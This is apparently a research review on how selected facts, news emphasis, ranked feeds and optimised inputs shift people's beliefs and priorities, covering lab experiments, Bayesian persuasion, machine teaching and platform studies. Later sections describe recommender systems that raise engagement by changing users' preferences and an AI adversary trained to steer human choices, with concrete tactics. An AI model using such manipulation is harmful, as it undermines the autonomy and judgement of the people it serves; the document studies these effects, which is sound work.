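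To combine all eight tasks, Enke used a scale on which 0 is the correct inference and 1 means ignoring the missing numbers. The group that saw filtered numbers scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher on average than the control group, depending on the method of analysis. Hardly anyone in that group consistently made half the correction, however. About half of them answered consistently across tasks, and 87% of those either corrected fully for the missing numbers or did not correct at all.

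The mistake also cost participants money, because Enke paid them according to their accuracy. Their expected payment for the estimates was €6.33 when they saw filtered numbers, compared with €10.32 in the control group. Unlike most studies of influence, this one shows that the selection changed people's answers, that they reasoned badly, and that they ended up worse off.

Enke then tested a version in which the computer hid numbers at random, so people had no biased filter to account for. They saw four numbers out of eight, and the best guess for each hidden one was 100. Many still averaged what was on the screen, so the biased filter wasn't the only difficulty. People also did better when the arithmetic was simpler, even though working out the missing numbers was just as hard. Many people seem never to have thought about the missing numbers, particularly when they were busy calculating.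 An on-screen reminder to consider the hidden numbers cut the error by about half.

Feedback didn't help. Participants who first did six practice tasks, and learned the true average each time, made the same mistake afterwards. This fits poorly with the finding of Jin and colleagues. Six tasks may be too few, or learning the true average may not be enough to draw people's attention to what was missing.

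The participants were small groups at one German university, working with abstract numbers, so the error could be larger or smaller in other settings. Outside the laboratory, nobody explains the filter, which should make people neglect it more often. But people may also be more suspicious of a salesman or a partisan newspaper than of a computer with no stake in their answer.

### Steering a judge who makes no mistakes

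People who reason perfectly and know the sender's methods are still not fully protected. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who wants to convict every defendant and a judge who wants the right verdict. The prosecutor and judge agree that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent person as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which tests to order and which witnesses to call, and must report the result honestly.

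With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, since guilt is less likely than innocence. With an investigation that always finds the truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones.

| Out of 100 defendants | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
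| Guilty | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 |
| The judge's verdict | Convicts 60 | Acquits 40 |

Of the 60 defendants whose result points to guilt, 30 are guilty, so the judge puts the probability of guilt at exactly 50% and convicts. (If she preferred to acquit in a tie, the prosecutor could still get convictions by letting slightly fewer innocent people fall into this group.) She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

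If the judge reasons correctly, her possible beliefs in guilt must average out to the 30% she started with, as they do here: $0.6 \times 50\% + 0.4 \times 0\% = 30\%$. But they can be spread around that average in different ways. She convicts at 50%, so making her more certain of guilt than that doesn't help the prosecutor. The best investigation for the prosecutor makes her barely willing to convict as often as possible, and completely sure of innocence the rest of the time.

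This leaves the judge no better or worse off than she would be with no evidence, but much worse off than she would be with a thorough investigation. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, convicting the 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 of the 70 innocent people. She would also have been right 70 times if she had ignored the investigation and acquitted everyone. A thorough investigation would have made her right every time.

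A stricter judge would be harder to exploit. If she starts with a probability $p$ of guilt and convicts only at some higher probability $t$ or above, the prosecutor can obtain convictions in at most $p/t$ of cases. With a starting probability of 30% and a standard of 90%, this is one-third, and about three of the 33 people convicted in every 100 cases would be innocent. The effect is therefore largest when people act on whatever seems more likely than not, as many shoppers and voters do.

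The model assumes the sender chooses the test in advance and cannot hide or distort the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that this is often roughly true. American prosecutors must disclose evidence that helps the defence, medical journals require researchers to register trials before starting them, and a school may adopt a coarse grading scale that hides differences between students. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication would give the sender more, so the 60% is an upper limit for this prosecutor.

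Their result also shows a limit of unravelling. Suspicion of silence can force a sender to disclose a test result, but it can't make him run a more informative test. Suppose the prosecutor could hide the test result but not forge it, and the judge knew which test he had ordered. She would treat silence as bad news for his case, and the verdicts would be the same as before.

This prosecutor is not a manipulator by Susser and colleagues' definition, since he hides nothing. Klenk would probably say that he is, because the prosecutor chose the investigation to win convictions and not to show the judge the truth. Kamenica (2019) calls what the prosecutor does persuasion, which he defines as influencing behaviour by providing information. He applies the theory only to people who understand how that information came about. Most people don't, so they are probably easier to influence than this judge.

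### Teaching a false belief with true examples

The prosecutor needs to know only when the judge will convict, but a sender who knows how someone learns from examples can choose which examples that person sees. *Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) defines this task as finding the best training set for a given learning method and target. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) describes a teacher who is almost omnipotent, knowing both the truth and how the learner will respond to any data, but who can communicate only through examples.

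Well-chosen examples can greatly reduce the number a learner needs. Suppose a learner has to find a cut-off on a scale from 0 to 1, where everything below the cut-off is "negative" and everything else is "positive". *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares three ways of finding it to within 0.001. The learner needs about 1,000 examples if they are random, but only about ten if it can choose which points to ask about, because each answer halves the remaining range. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs to give only two examples, one just below it and one just above.

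In general, the teacher looks for a set of examples $D$ that solves

$$\min_{D}\; \text{Risk}(\hat\theta) + \eta\,\text{Cost}(D), \qquad \text{where } \hat\theta = \text{Learn}(D)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is what the learner ends up believing, the risk is its distance from the teacher's target, the cost is usually the number of examples, and $\eta$ sets how much weight the cost gets. The formula doesn't require the target to be true. Zhu and colleagues use the same mathematics for a geologist choosing rocks to show students and for an attacker sending a spam filter emails designed to make it let spam through.

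If the teacher's target is false, the outcome depends on how the learner uses examples. Suppose the true cut-off is 0.3, the teacher wants the learner to believe 0.7, and the learner keeps every cut-off that fits all the examples so far. Every correctly labelled example fits 0.3, so the teacher can't make the learner rule it out without mislabelling an example. The teacher can still leave the learner badly informed using only correct labels. After a negative example just below 0.3 and a positive one at 1, a learner who guesses the midpoint of the remaining cut-offs will say 0.65. But the learner still hasn't ruled out 0.3, and one more example, such as a positive at 0.5, would show that 0.65 is wrong.

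A learner who estimates frequencies has no such protection, because no single case can contradict a claim about how often something happens. Suppose the learner takes the success rate among the cases shown as the overall rate. For the treatment that helps 60% of patients, a teacher can convey the true rate by showing three successes and two failures, or a false rate of 40% by showing two successes and three failures. Both sets contain five real patients, so the teacher needs neither a lie nor extra examples to teach the false rate. SILO's *Optimal Teaching*, the summary of a seminar talk, describes a similar procedure for some learners who use Bayes' rule. An algorithm first works out which summary statistics the learner should see, then finds examples that produce them.

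Selection is so effective in medicine, crime reporting and politics partly because most claims that matter in those fields are about rates, and there are nearly always true cases on both sides to choose from. By contrast, one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, whichever other swans a person sees.

A learner's caution helps less if the teacher knows about it. Some statistical methods shrink every estimate towards zero to avoid overreacting to a few examples. Zhu and colleagues show that a teacher who knows the amount of shrinkage can cancel it out with a more extreme example, such as one twice as large for a learner that halves every estimate.

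Most work in this field assumes that learners don't know they are being taught and treat the examples as a random sample, much as Enke's participants did. Learners who know that the teacher is trying to help can learn from fewer examples, because they can consider why the teacher chose those examples. The same trust would presumably make them easier for a hostile teacher to mislead. All these results require the teacher to know the learner's rules or discover them by testing the learner, and nobody has such an exact description of a person. Finding the best examples is also hard to compute, even for simple learners. A real sender would therefore achieve much less than the two-example proofs show is possible in principle.

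### Sharing only the convenient research

In 1954 the tobacco industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised studies favourable to the industry and questioned the others. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a computer model to test whether this kind of selection could work even if every study were done honestly.

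In the model, scientists compare a familiar treatment A, which works half the time, with a new treatment B, which is slightly better. They don't know whether B is slightly better or slightly worse. Those who lean towards B test it, share the results with colleagues and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policymakers do no research, but they start out doubting B and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and shows the policymakers only those that make B look worse than A.

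In many of the simulations, the scientists agreed on the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite. Nobody had falsified or suppressed anything, and the policymakers could still hear from scientists directly.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose B works 55% of the time, each study has ten patients and every scientist tests B. Because B's success rate can only be 55% or 45%, each success multiplies the odds that B is better by a fixed factor, and each failure divides them by the same factor. Only the surplus of successes over failures therefore matters. The average study has a surplus of one success (5.5 against 4.5). About 26% of studies favour A, and those have an average surplus of three failures. By passing them all on, the propagandist adds about 0.79 surplus failures for every study in the field. A policymaker must therefore hear directly from about 79% of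 the scientists before the combined evidence starts to favour B.

| Patients per study | Studies that favour A | Share of scientists a policymaker must hear from |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 79% |
| 100 | 13% | 8% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

In the simulations, too, policymakers did better when they listened to more scientists, when B was more clearly superior, and when studies were larger. They often did worse when there were more scientists in total, because they still listened to the same number while the propagandist had more misleading results to choose from. For the same total number of patients, a few large studies protected policymakers better than many small ones.

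Weatherall and colleagues also modelled a propagandist who runs new studies and publishes only the convenient ones. The best strategy was to make the studies as small as possible. With 1,000 patients, the propagandist could run 1,000 single-patient studies and publish only the 450 or so failures, making B appear never to work. A single study of all 1,000 patients would almost certainly have favoured B, leaving the propagandist nothing to publish. Using other people's research instead was often even more effective.

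Selection can mislead without bad intent. In another version, policymakers got all their information from a journalist who reported one study on each side in every round, which slowed their acceptance of the truth. In the ten-patient case above, a balanced pair of studies moves beliefs only about a quarter as far as two studies picked at random. American broadcasters were under a similar rule, the Fairness Doctrine, from 1949 to 1987. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue that the tobacco industry used it to get its preferred research on air.

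Weatherall and colleagues describe the policymakers as updating rationally on all the evidence they have, but this is true only in a narrow sense, because the policymakers treat the propagandist's studies as if nobody had selected them. Weatherall and colleagues thus assume selection neglect and work out its consequences. A policymaker who knew how the studies were selected could correct for it, like the informed reader in the trial example. Policymakers in the model may also count a study twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence, but the pattern remained. The simulations make it more plausible that the tobacco strategy delayed regulation, but they can't show by how much, since smoking's popularity and the industry's payments to politicians could also have delayed it.

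### A new politics textbook in China

Evidence from real life is harder to interpret, because senders usually change more than the choice of facts. The best large example is from China, where the government introduced new high school politics textbooks between 2004 and 2010 with the stated aim of shaping students' beliefs. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (*Curriculum and Ideology*, 2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates who had entered high school between 2006 and 2009 in 29 provinces.

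Provinces switched to the new textbooks in different years, and only for students entering high school. In a province that switched in 2007, students who entered in 2006 used the old books for all three years, while those who entered in 2007 used the new ones. VoxEU's *Curriculum and ideology* describes how researchers compared neighbouring year groups within a province and adjusted for differences between the same year groups in provinces where the curriculum had not changed. This removes the effects of lasting differences between provinces and of national changes over time. Nearly 95% of students picked out the textbook cover expected for their province and year, which is strong evidence that they had used those books.

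| Area | Students who had the new textbooks, compared with the old |
|---|---|
| Government | Trusted officials more and thought bribery less common and less effective |
| Democracy | Considered China more democratic, and were more sceptical of unconstrained democracy |
| Economy | More sceptical of free markets |
| National identity | No statistically significant change |
| Environment | Moved away from the government's aim of greater concern |
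| Behaviour | Invested less in stocks and bonds, with no significant change in political activity or in cooperation with ethnic minorities |

These results are notable because the students knew that the Communist Party had a political interest in what they learned, and many could read other views online. Cantoni and colleagues had thought students might discount the textbooks or even react against them. Something like that may have happened on the environment, though the researchers suggest that students saw environmental protection as a threat to economic growth, another government goal.

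The comparison between year groups gives good evidence that the new curriculum changed what students said they believed. Provinces did not switch at random, since each waited until it had trained its teachers. This would distort the results only if something else at the time of the switch affected one year group and not the one before it. Students might also have given the answers they thought were expected, but Cantoni and colleagues worded the questions so that they didn't resemble an exam, and the pattern of answers doesn't look like an attempt to be correct. The drop in investment, though self-reported, also suggests that some of the change was real. The effect on other students could be larger or smaller, because Peking University admits some of the best students in the country, who may be better at spotting a slant or may have absorbed their textbooks more thoroughly than most.

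The study is much weaker evidence about the effect of selecting facts, because the new books changed the facts, the arguments, the emphasis and the material for the university entrance exam all at once, and the survey can't separate their effects. The old books also came from the government, so the study compares two official versions, with no neutral one. It also doesn't show that the students' judgement got worse. Some of the beliefs, such as how common bribery is, have a right answer that the survey didn't measure, while others, such as how much to trust free markets, depend partly on a person's values.

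## Shifting what people think matters

The new Chinese textbooks changed the emphasis of lessons as well as their content. Emphasis alone can affect a decision, because someone who learns nothing new may still choose differently after coming to care more about one consideration than another.

### Beliefs, weights and values

Suppose a voter scores two plans out of 10 on the economy and on safety. Plan A scores 8 on the economy and 3 on safety, while plan B scores 4 on the economy and 8 on safety. The voter multiplies each score by the weight they give that concern and adds the results.

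| Weight on economy | Weight on safety | Option A | Option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 5.6 | A |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 6.4 | B |

The voter believes exactly the same things about both plans in each row. If $w$ is the weight on the economy and $1-w$ the weight on safety, A wins when

$$8w + 3(1-w) > 4w + 8(1-w)$$

which simplifies to $w > 5/9$, or about 0.56. A voter who starts at 0.6 therefore switches after a small change in priorities, while one who starts at 0.9 would need a very large one.

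A change of belief can produce the same switch. If the voter keeps the original weights but decides that B deserves a 5 on the economy, B wins by 6.2 to 6.0. An experimenter who sees only the choice can't tell whether the weights or the beliefs changed, and so has to measure beliefs separately.

Values are the lasting aims, such as security or fairness, that a person brings to many choices. A voter who reads that burglaries have doubled and then gives safety more weight may be applying the same values to a new belief. A change in values should also affect unrelated decisions and last after the news coverage ends.

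People's factual beliefs can change a lot without changing their preferences. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run with Focus Online, a large German news site. Volunteers saw a copy of its home page containing either a true story or a false one with the opposite message. After reading that crime was falling, 68.5% of people correctly said so, compared with 35.2% of those who read that it was rising. Yet the two groups gave almost the same answers about how safe they felt walking after dark and whether to allow facial recognition in public places. Experiments on unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap had similar results. Readers saw only one short item, though, and a person's view of facial recognition may not depend much on last year's crime figures.

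### Setting the agenda

Agenda-setting is the idea that news coverage affects which problems people consider important, because problems in the news come to mind more readily. For *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues in the 1968 presidential campaign. They also measured how much attention each issue received in the newspapers, magazines and television news that served those voters. The correlation between the voters' emphasis on the issues and that of major news stories was 0.967, out of a maximum of 1.

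The match is weaker evidence than it looks. It covers only a handful of issues, and because it compares group totals, it can't show that a voter who read more about crime worried more about it. McCombs and Shaw thought the coverage was unlikely to be following these voters' concerns, since none of the nine outlets was based in Chapel Hill. But voters and editors may both have been responding to events, and the Vietnam War would have worried people however prominently newspapers covered it. McCombs and Shaw accepted that their correlations didn't prove agenda-setting.

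An experiment can separate the effect of news coverage from the effect of the events themselves. In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) invited residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to watch what they thought were recordings of the previous evening's news. The researchers had secretly inserted old stories about one problem and removed other stories. In the first experiment, 13 people saw 18 minutes of stories about weaknesses in American defence, spread over four days, and 15 saw none. A day after the last broadcast, defence had risen from sixth to second in the first group's ranking of eight national problems but hadn't moved in the other group's.

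In a second experiment, pollution rose from fifth to second in importance among people who saw stories about it, and defence rose from sixth to fourth. People who saw stories about inflation didn't come to see it as more important, probably because they had already rated its importance at 18.5 out of 20.

People who remembered more of the stories didn't change their priorities more. Viewers who argued with the stories in their heads resisted the change, and they tended to know more about politics. This suggests that the stories affected priorities mainly by drawing attention to a problem. However, the inserted stories also claimed that American defences were inadequate. A viewer could forget the details and still come to believe that the problem was worse than they had thought, which is a good reason to give defence more weight.

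Coverage may also change how people judge a leader, an effect called priming. Among viewers who saw the defence stories in the second experiment, the correlation between their rating of President Carter's record on defence and their rating of his overall performance was 0.88, compared with 0.53 among the other viewers. The gaps for pollution (0.63 against 0.42) and inflation (0.63 against 0.39) were smaller. Only 14 or 15 people saw each set of stories, and with groups that small, only the defence gap is large enough that it would rarely arise by chance. Even that result is probably weaker evidence than it appears, because Iyengar and colleagues randomly assigned whole viewing sessions of five to ten people, so they had fewer independent comparisons than viewers.

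The correlation could also rise without any change in weights. Someone who already disliked Carter might watch the defence stories and lower their opinion of his defence record to match. Gabriel Lenz, a political scientist, found something similar in 2009 when he re-examined four well-known cases of priming, using repeated surveys of the same people. People had learned from the coverage where the parties stood, and had then adopted their own party's position. He found little sign that they had given the issue more weight.

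*How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) describes a much larger test with 48 mostly small American news outlets. In each of 35 experiments, two to five outlets agreed to publish articles on the same subject, and the researchers randomly chose which of two similar weeks the articles would appear in. The experiments covered 11 policy areas, such as immigration and climate.

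The articles led people to write about 13,000 more posts on Twitter about the broad policy area during the week, an increase of 10.4%. King and colleagues report a 62.7% increase because they compare the week's extra posts with the number on an average day. The number of posts rose partly because more people took part. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the view taken in the articles, although this could be because different people spoke up rather than because anyone changed their mind. The experiment gives strong evidence that a few small outlets can change what people discuss, but it didn't measure how much weight people gave those subjects when making a decision.

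### Changing the news people get

Two experiments changed the news people saw for weeks or months. In the first, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla used television viewing data to find heavy viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, and offered some of them $15 an hour to watch its more liberal rival CNN during September 2020. According to an interview in Picot's *Priority Theme Spotlight*, viewers had to pass quizzes about the programmes to be paid, and they answered 12.4 of 15 questions correctly on average. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, 304 of the 763 people in the study received the offer, and they watched CNN for an average of 5.8 hours a week.

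The second experiment, in Chen and Yang's *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), gave university students in Beijing 18 months of free access to tools for getting round China's internet censorship. For the first four months, some students also received newsletters about foreign news sites and small payments for answering news quizzes. The Stanford research brief *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* (SCCEI) reports that fewer than 5% of students without this encouragement used the tools to read foreign news. Students who received it went from spending almost no time on the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* to 5.6 minutes a week.

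| | Fox viewers paid to watch CNN | Beijing students who began reading foreign news |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Less likely to think Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal votes | Knew more about censored events and were more pessimistic about economic growth |
| Priorities and plans | Considered Fox's main issues less important and COVID-19 more important | 64% more likely to plan graduate study abroad |
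| Political attitudes | Rated Trump 3 points lower on a feeling scale | Trust in the government 21% lower |
| Little or no change | Vote choice, trust in Biden, and attitudes to policing, climate change and race | |
| Later | Mostly back to earlier views after two months | Changes still present at the end of the 18 months |

The change in the Fox viewers' priorities was one of the largest effects. Broockman and Kalla's working paper reported that people paid to watch CNN were 11 percentage points less likely to say that the president should focus on violent protesters more than on the coronavirus. The viewers had also learned new facts, so this wasn't purely a change in how much weight they gave each issue. Lempinen (2022) reported in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* that Fox told its viewers almost nothing about how much higher infection rates were in the United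 States than in other countries. A viewer who learns this has good reason to worry more about the virus.

It is hard to say whether the experiment improved or damaged anyone's judgement, because Broockman and Kalla found that both channels left out facts that were inconvenient for their side. CNN, for example, gave much less coverage to the agreements Trump had helped to arrange between Israel and two Arab countries. Viewers who switched channels exchanged one selection of facts for another, and selection neglect would be a problem with either. However, they did become less likely to believe that Fox would report it if Trump did something bad.

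Lempinen says that after two months the Fox viewers had returned almost completely to their earlier viewing habits and opinions. The election had taken place in the meantime, so going back to Fox may not be the only reason their opinions reverted.

The Beijing students, by contrast, kept reading after their payments ended at four months. Chen and Yang report in an earlier draft that about 23% of the newly exposed students later paid for uncensored access themselves. In the same draft, the typical student moved from the 47th percentile before the experiment to the 55th at the end, across all the outcomes that changed. This is a shift of about 0.2 standard deviations if the scores follow a bell curve. The changes lasted more than a year after the encouragement ended, but the students were still getting foreign news, and they may also have found it more novel than the Fox viewers found CNN.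 The two experiments suggest that changed priorities last as long as the change in news does, and neither shows that a short period of exposure has a permanent effect.

### Ranked feeds

Social media companies control attention more continuously than a news editor can. Their programs rank the posts in each user's feed, usually by how likely that user is to click, comment or keep watching. In 2020, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to test the political effects of this ranking on tens of thousands of consenting users.

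For three months around the US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Their political knowledge and their hostility towards the other party did not change detectably. In another experiment in the series, Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, which left people knowing less about the news but didn't change their attitudes. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut content from like-minded sources by about a third and also found no effect on attitudes.

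These experiments were large enough to detect quite small effects, so they are strong evidence that changing a feed for three months did not transform users' politics in 2020. They are weaker evidence about ranking in general. A newest-first feed has its own biases, and users had already spent years with the ranked one. In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced untrustworthy news in its normal feed, so for part of the study the control group saw less of it than usual. The experiments' main outcomes were also polarisation, knowledge and participation, rather than the weight people gave to different problems.

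Researchers have since found ways to test feeds without a platform's help. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues built a browser extension that changed the order of posts on X. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic practices, and the extension moved them up or down the feed. About 1,250 people used it for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Those who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about 2 points colder.

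The change is small, but it took only ten days, and the researchers compare it to about three years of the long-term trend in the United States. Unlike a newest-first feed, the extension changed one specific kind of content, which may explain why it had an effect when the Meta experiments found none. The experiment was too short to show whether the effect would grow with longer use or fade once people stopped.

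The best evidence about priorities comes from another experiment on X, which Germain Gauthier and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. In 2023 they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the ranked feed or a newest-first feed for seven weeks. Switching people from the newest-first feed to the ranked one made them about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasised, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They also became more critical of the criminal investigations into Trump. Their party loyalties and feelings about the other party did not change significantly.

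Turning the ranked feed off had no comparable effect. People kept following the conservative activists the ranked feed had led them to follow, so those activists' posts still appeared in their newest-first feed. This might help explain the Meta results, since an experiment that only removes the algorithm can miss an influence that has already changed whom people follow. However, the users whose priorities shifted had originally chosen the newest-first feed, which most people don't, so the effect may differ in size for typical users.

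Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a copy of YouTube with slanted recommendations. The slant had only limited effects on policy attitudes, at least over a short session. Taken together, the evidence suggests that feeds can shift people's priorities and feelings by a few points, but that their positions on policy are harder to change.

### Recommenders that gain by changing preferences

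A recommender system, the program that chooses what to show each user, could have a reason to change what people want. Micah Carroll and colleagues analysed this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) and again in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their 2024 model, a person has preferences $\theta_t$ at time $t$, and the system's action $a_t$ affects both what happens now and what the person will prefer next. One natural goal for the system is to maximise

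$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the current situation and $R_{\theta_t}$ measures how much the person likes the result, judged by their preferences at that moment. The system can raise this total by giving people what they already want, or by making them want something that is easier to provide.

In an invented example, a viewer gets 6 points of enjoyment a day from documentaries and 5 from angry political clips. If the system shows them the clips for five days in a row, their tastes change, and from then on they get 9 points a day from the clips and 3 from documentaries. The next table compares 30 days of documentaries with 30 days of clips under different standards.

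| Tastes used to judge the 30 days | Documentaries | Angry clips |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes on each day | 180 | 250 |
| Original tastes throughout | 180 | 150 |
| Changed tastes throughout | 90 | 270 |

A system that maximizes total enjoyment over the whole period will show the clips, because it loses a point a day for five days and then gains three a day for the remaining 25. It doesn't need an explicit representation of the viewer's tastes or a political aim. A system that maximized only today's score would choose documentaries, since 6 is more than 5. Looking further ahead creates the incentive to change people's tastes, although a system that doesn't look ahead could still change them by accident.

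It is also hard to say that the viewer in this example is worse off, because they would have rejected the clips before the change but would choose them afterwards. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible goals for such a system and found that each either left room for undesirable influence or made the system too cautious. For example, a system that judged everything by a person's initial preferences could not help someone who later came to enjoy opera for good reasons.

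In the 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users. Recommenders trained to maximise long-term engagement changed the users' preferences in ways that made them easier to engage. The researchers then estimated how preferences would have developed under recommendations they considered safe, and penalised the system for shifting preferences away from that path, which reduced the manipulation. The result shows that the incentive can work as described, but not that real people's tastes change this way, because the researchers wrote the rules for how the simulated users' tastes changed.

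There is evidence for parts of this process in people. Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues (2018) showed people song recommendations that were actually random, and these changed how much people were willing to pay for the songs. On X, the ranked feed both raised engagement and shifted users' political priorities. Neither result shows that a system gained engagement by changing what people wanted. In the song study, nobody was optimising for long-term engagement, and on X, more interesting posts alone might explain the extra engagement.

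A direct test would randomly assign users to recommenders that plan over different lengths of time, then measure the users' tastes away from the platform. If the recommenders that plan further ahead changed those tastes more, and the users whose tastes changed most later spent more time on the platform, the results would strongly support Carroll and colleagues' account. There doesn't seem to be a published experiment of this kind on a major platform.

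### Whether there was a settled preference to change

All this assumes people had priorities before anyone influenced them. Many psychologists think people partly construct their preferences when someone asks for them. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found some of the best evidence in 1971 by offering people pairs of bets. In each pair, one bet gave a high chance of winning a small amount, and the other gave a low chance of winning a large amount. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversal among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino who were playing with their own money.

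If people looked up a stored preference, both methods should have put the bets in the same order. The usual explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. In terms of the voting example, the question changes how much weight people give each factor.

The political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued in 1992 that survey answers work in a similar way. People hold many conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever come to mind. On this view, a week of defence stories changes the mix of considerations people draw on without replacing their old priorities. The effect should fade when the mix changes again, as seems to have happened with the Fox viewers.

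Some preferences are more settled than this. The Fox viewers' votes and their attitudes to race and climate change hardly moved, and well-informed viewers resisted the edited newscasts. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) analysed American surveys that questioned the same people three times over four years. Most changes in people's answers looked like temporary movement around a stable personal baseline, and lasting change was more likely among younger people. This is evidence against the idea that ordinary media exposure regularly makes lasting changes to people's values, though it can't rule out slower change over decades or influence before adulthood.

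However, a constructed answer can persist. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) asked 140 people for their opinions on political issues, secretly switched some of their answers to the opposite side, and then showed them the results. People corrected only about half of the altered answers. A week later, their opinions were still shifted towards the altered answers, and the shift was larger among those asked to explain them. Giving reasons for a view seems to help people adopt it, which might also be why some people drift towards the opinions that a writing assistant suggests. The experiment was small and followed people for only a week, so it doesn't show that an induced opinion becomes a lasting value.

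A temporary shift in priorities can be enough to change a decision made on a fixed date. The voter in the weighting example could lower the economy's weight from 0.6 to 0.55 during the last week of a campaign, vote for B, and return to 0.6 the following week. A survey a month later would not detect the shift that changed the vote.

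## Optimising inputs against a model of the person

Machine teaching requires the exact rules by which the learner learns. Nobody has these rules for a real person, but a model of the person can be used instead. Researchers have used such models to find inputs that steer people's choices.

### Training one program to steer another

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, did this in three steps. They first fitted a learner model to the choices of people doing a simple task under ordinary conditions. The model was a recurrent neural network, a program that keeps a running summary of past choices and rewards and uses it to give a probability for each option the person might choose next. Training adjusts the network's internal settings, $\Theta$, to make the following total as small as possible:

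$$L(\Theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log \pi_t^n(a_t^n)$$

Here $a_t^n$ is the choice person $n$ made on trial $t$, and $\pi_t^n(a_t^n)$ is the probability the model gave to that choice. A probability of 0.8 adds 0.22 to the total, while a probability of 0.2 adds 1.61, so training favours settings that give high probabilities to the choices people made.

Next, the researchers froze the learner model and used reinforcement learning to train another program, the adversary, to control it. The adversary chose what the learner model would see or win, and scored points when the learner model behaved as the researchers wanted. Over many attempts, it gradually came to repeat the choices that scored well. This took hundreds of thousands of training steps, far too many to run with live participants.

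Finally, they let the adversary set the outcomes for real people. In this step the learner model updated its summary from each person's choices instead of making choices itself, and the adversary used that summary to decide what to do next. The learner model can be very small. For the first task below, Dezfouli and colleagues used a network with only ten memory units.

### Fifty rewards on two squares

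In the first task, people chose between two squares on a screen 100 times. A smiley face meant they had won a cent, and a sad face meant they had won nothing. They never saw what the other square would have paid. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether one square, both or neither would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, so that it couldn't just reward the target square every time.

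The learner model was trained on the choices of 484 people. When the researchers tested the adversary on 157 new people, the participants chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from people with no preference. The learner model itself chose the target more often, 76.4% of the time, perhaps because the new participants differed from the people whose choices it was trained on.

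The adversary's main tactic was to assign the other square's rewards when the person wouldn't see them. It began with a run of rewards on the target square. Once the person had settled on that square, it used up the 25 rewards required on the other one. Meanwhile it rewarded the target only now and then, saving rewards for later, and briefly increased them if the person began to drift away. One simulated person tended to try the other square once, win nothing and switch back, so the adversary put a reward on the other square just after each of these visits.

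The tactics depend on an accurate model of the learner. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a second adversary against Q-learning, a standard formula that estimates the reward from each option and updates the estimate after every result. This adversary got Q-learners to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but got the model of human choices to do so only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained on human data got Q-learners to choose the target only 55.2% of the time. A sender with a poor model of the audience would therefore gain little from this method.

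### Mistakes and money

Unlike the choice between two equally rewarded squares, the second task had right and wrong answers. Over 350 trials, people had to press the space bar for a common shape and hold back for a rare one, which appeared on 10% of trials. The adversary controlled only which trials showed the rare shape. People averaged 9.5 errors when the order was random, and a new group of 139 people averaged 11.7 with the adversary's order.

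The adversary put more of the rare shapes near the end, when people were more likely to press the bar by mistake, but it still spread them out, presumably because a dense cluster would have made people more alert. It had no information about how each participant was responding, so a general model of people was enough. The result is direct evidence of worse performance, but the effect was small, at 2.2 extra errors in 350 trials, and the errors were slips of attention more than bad judgements.

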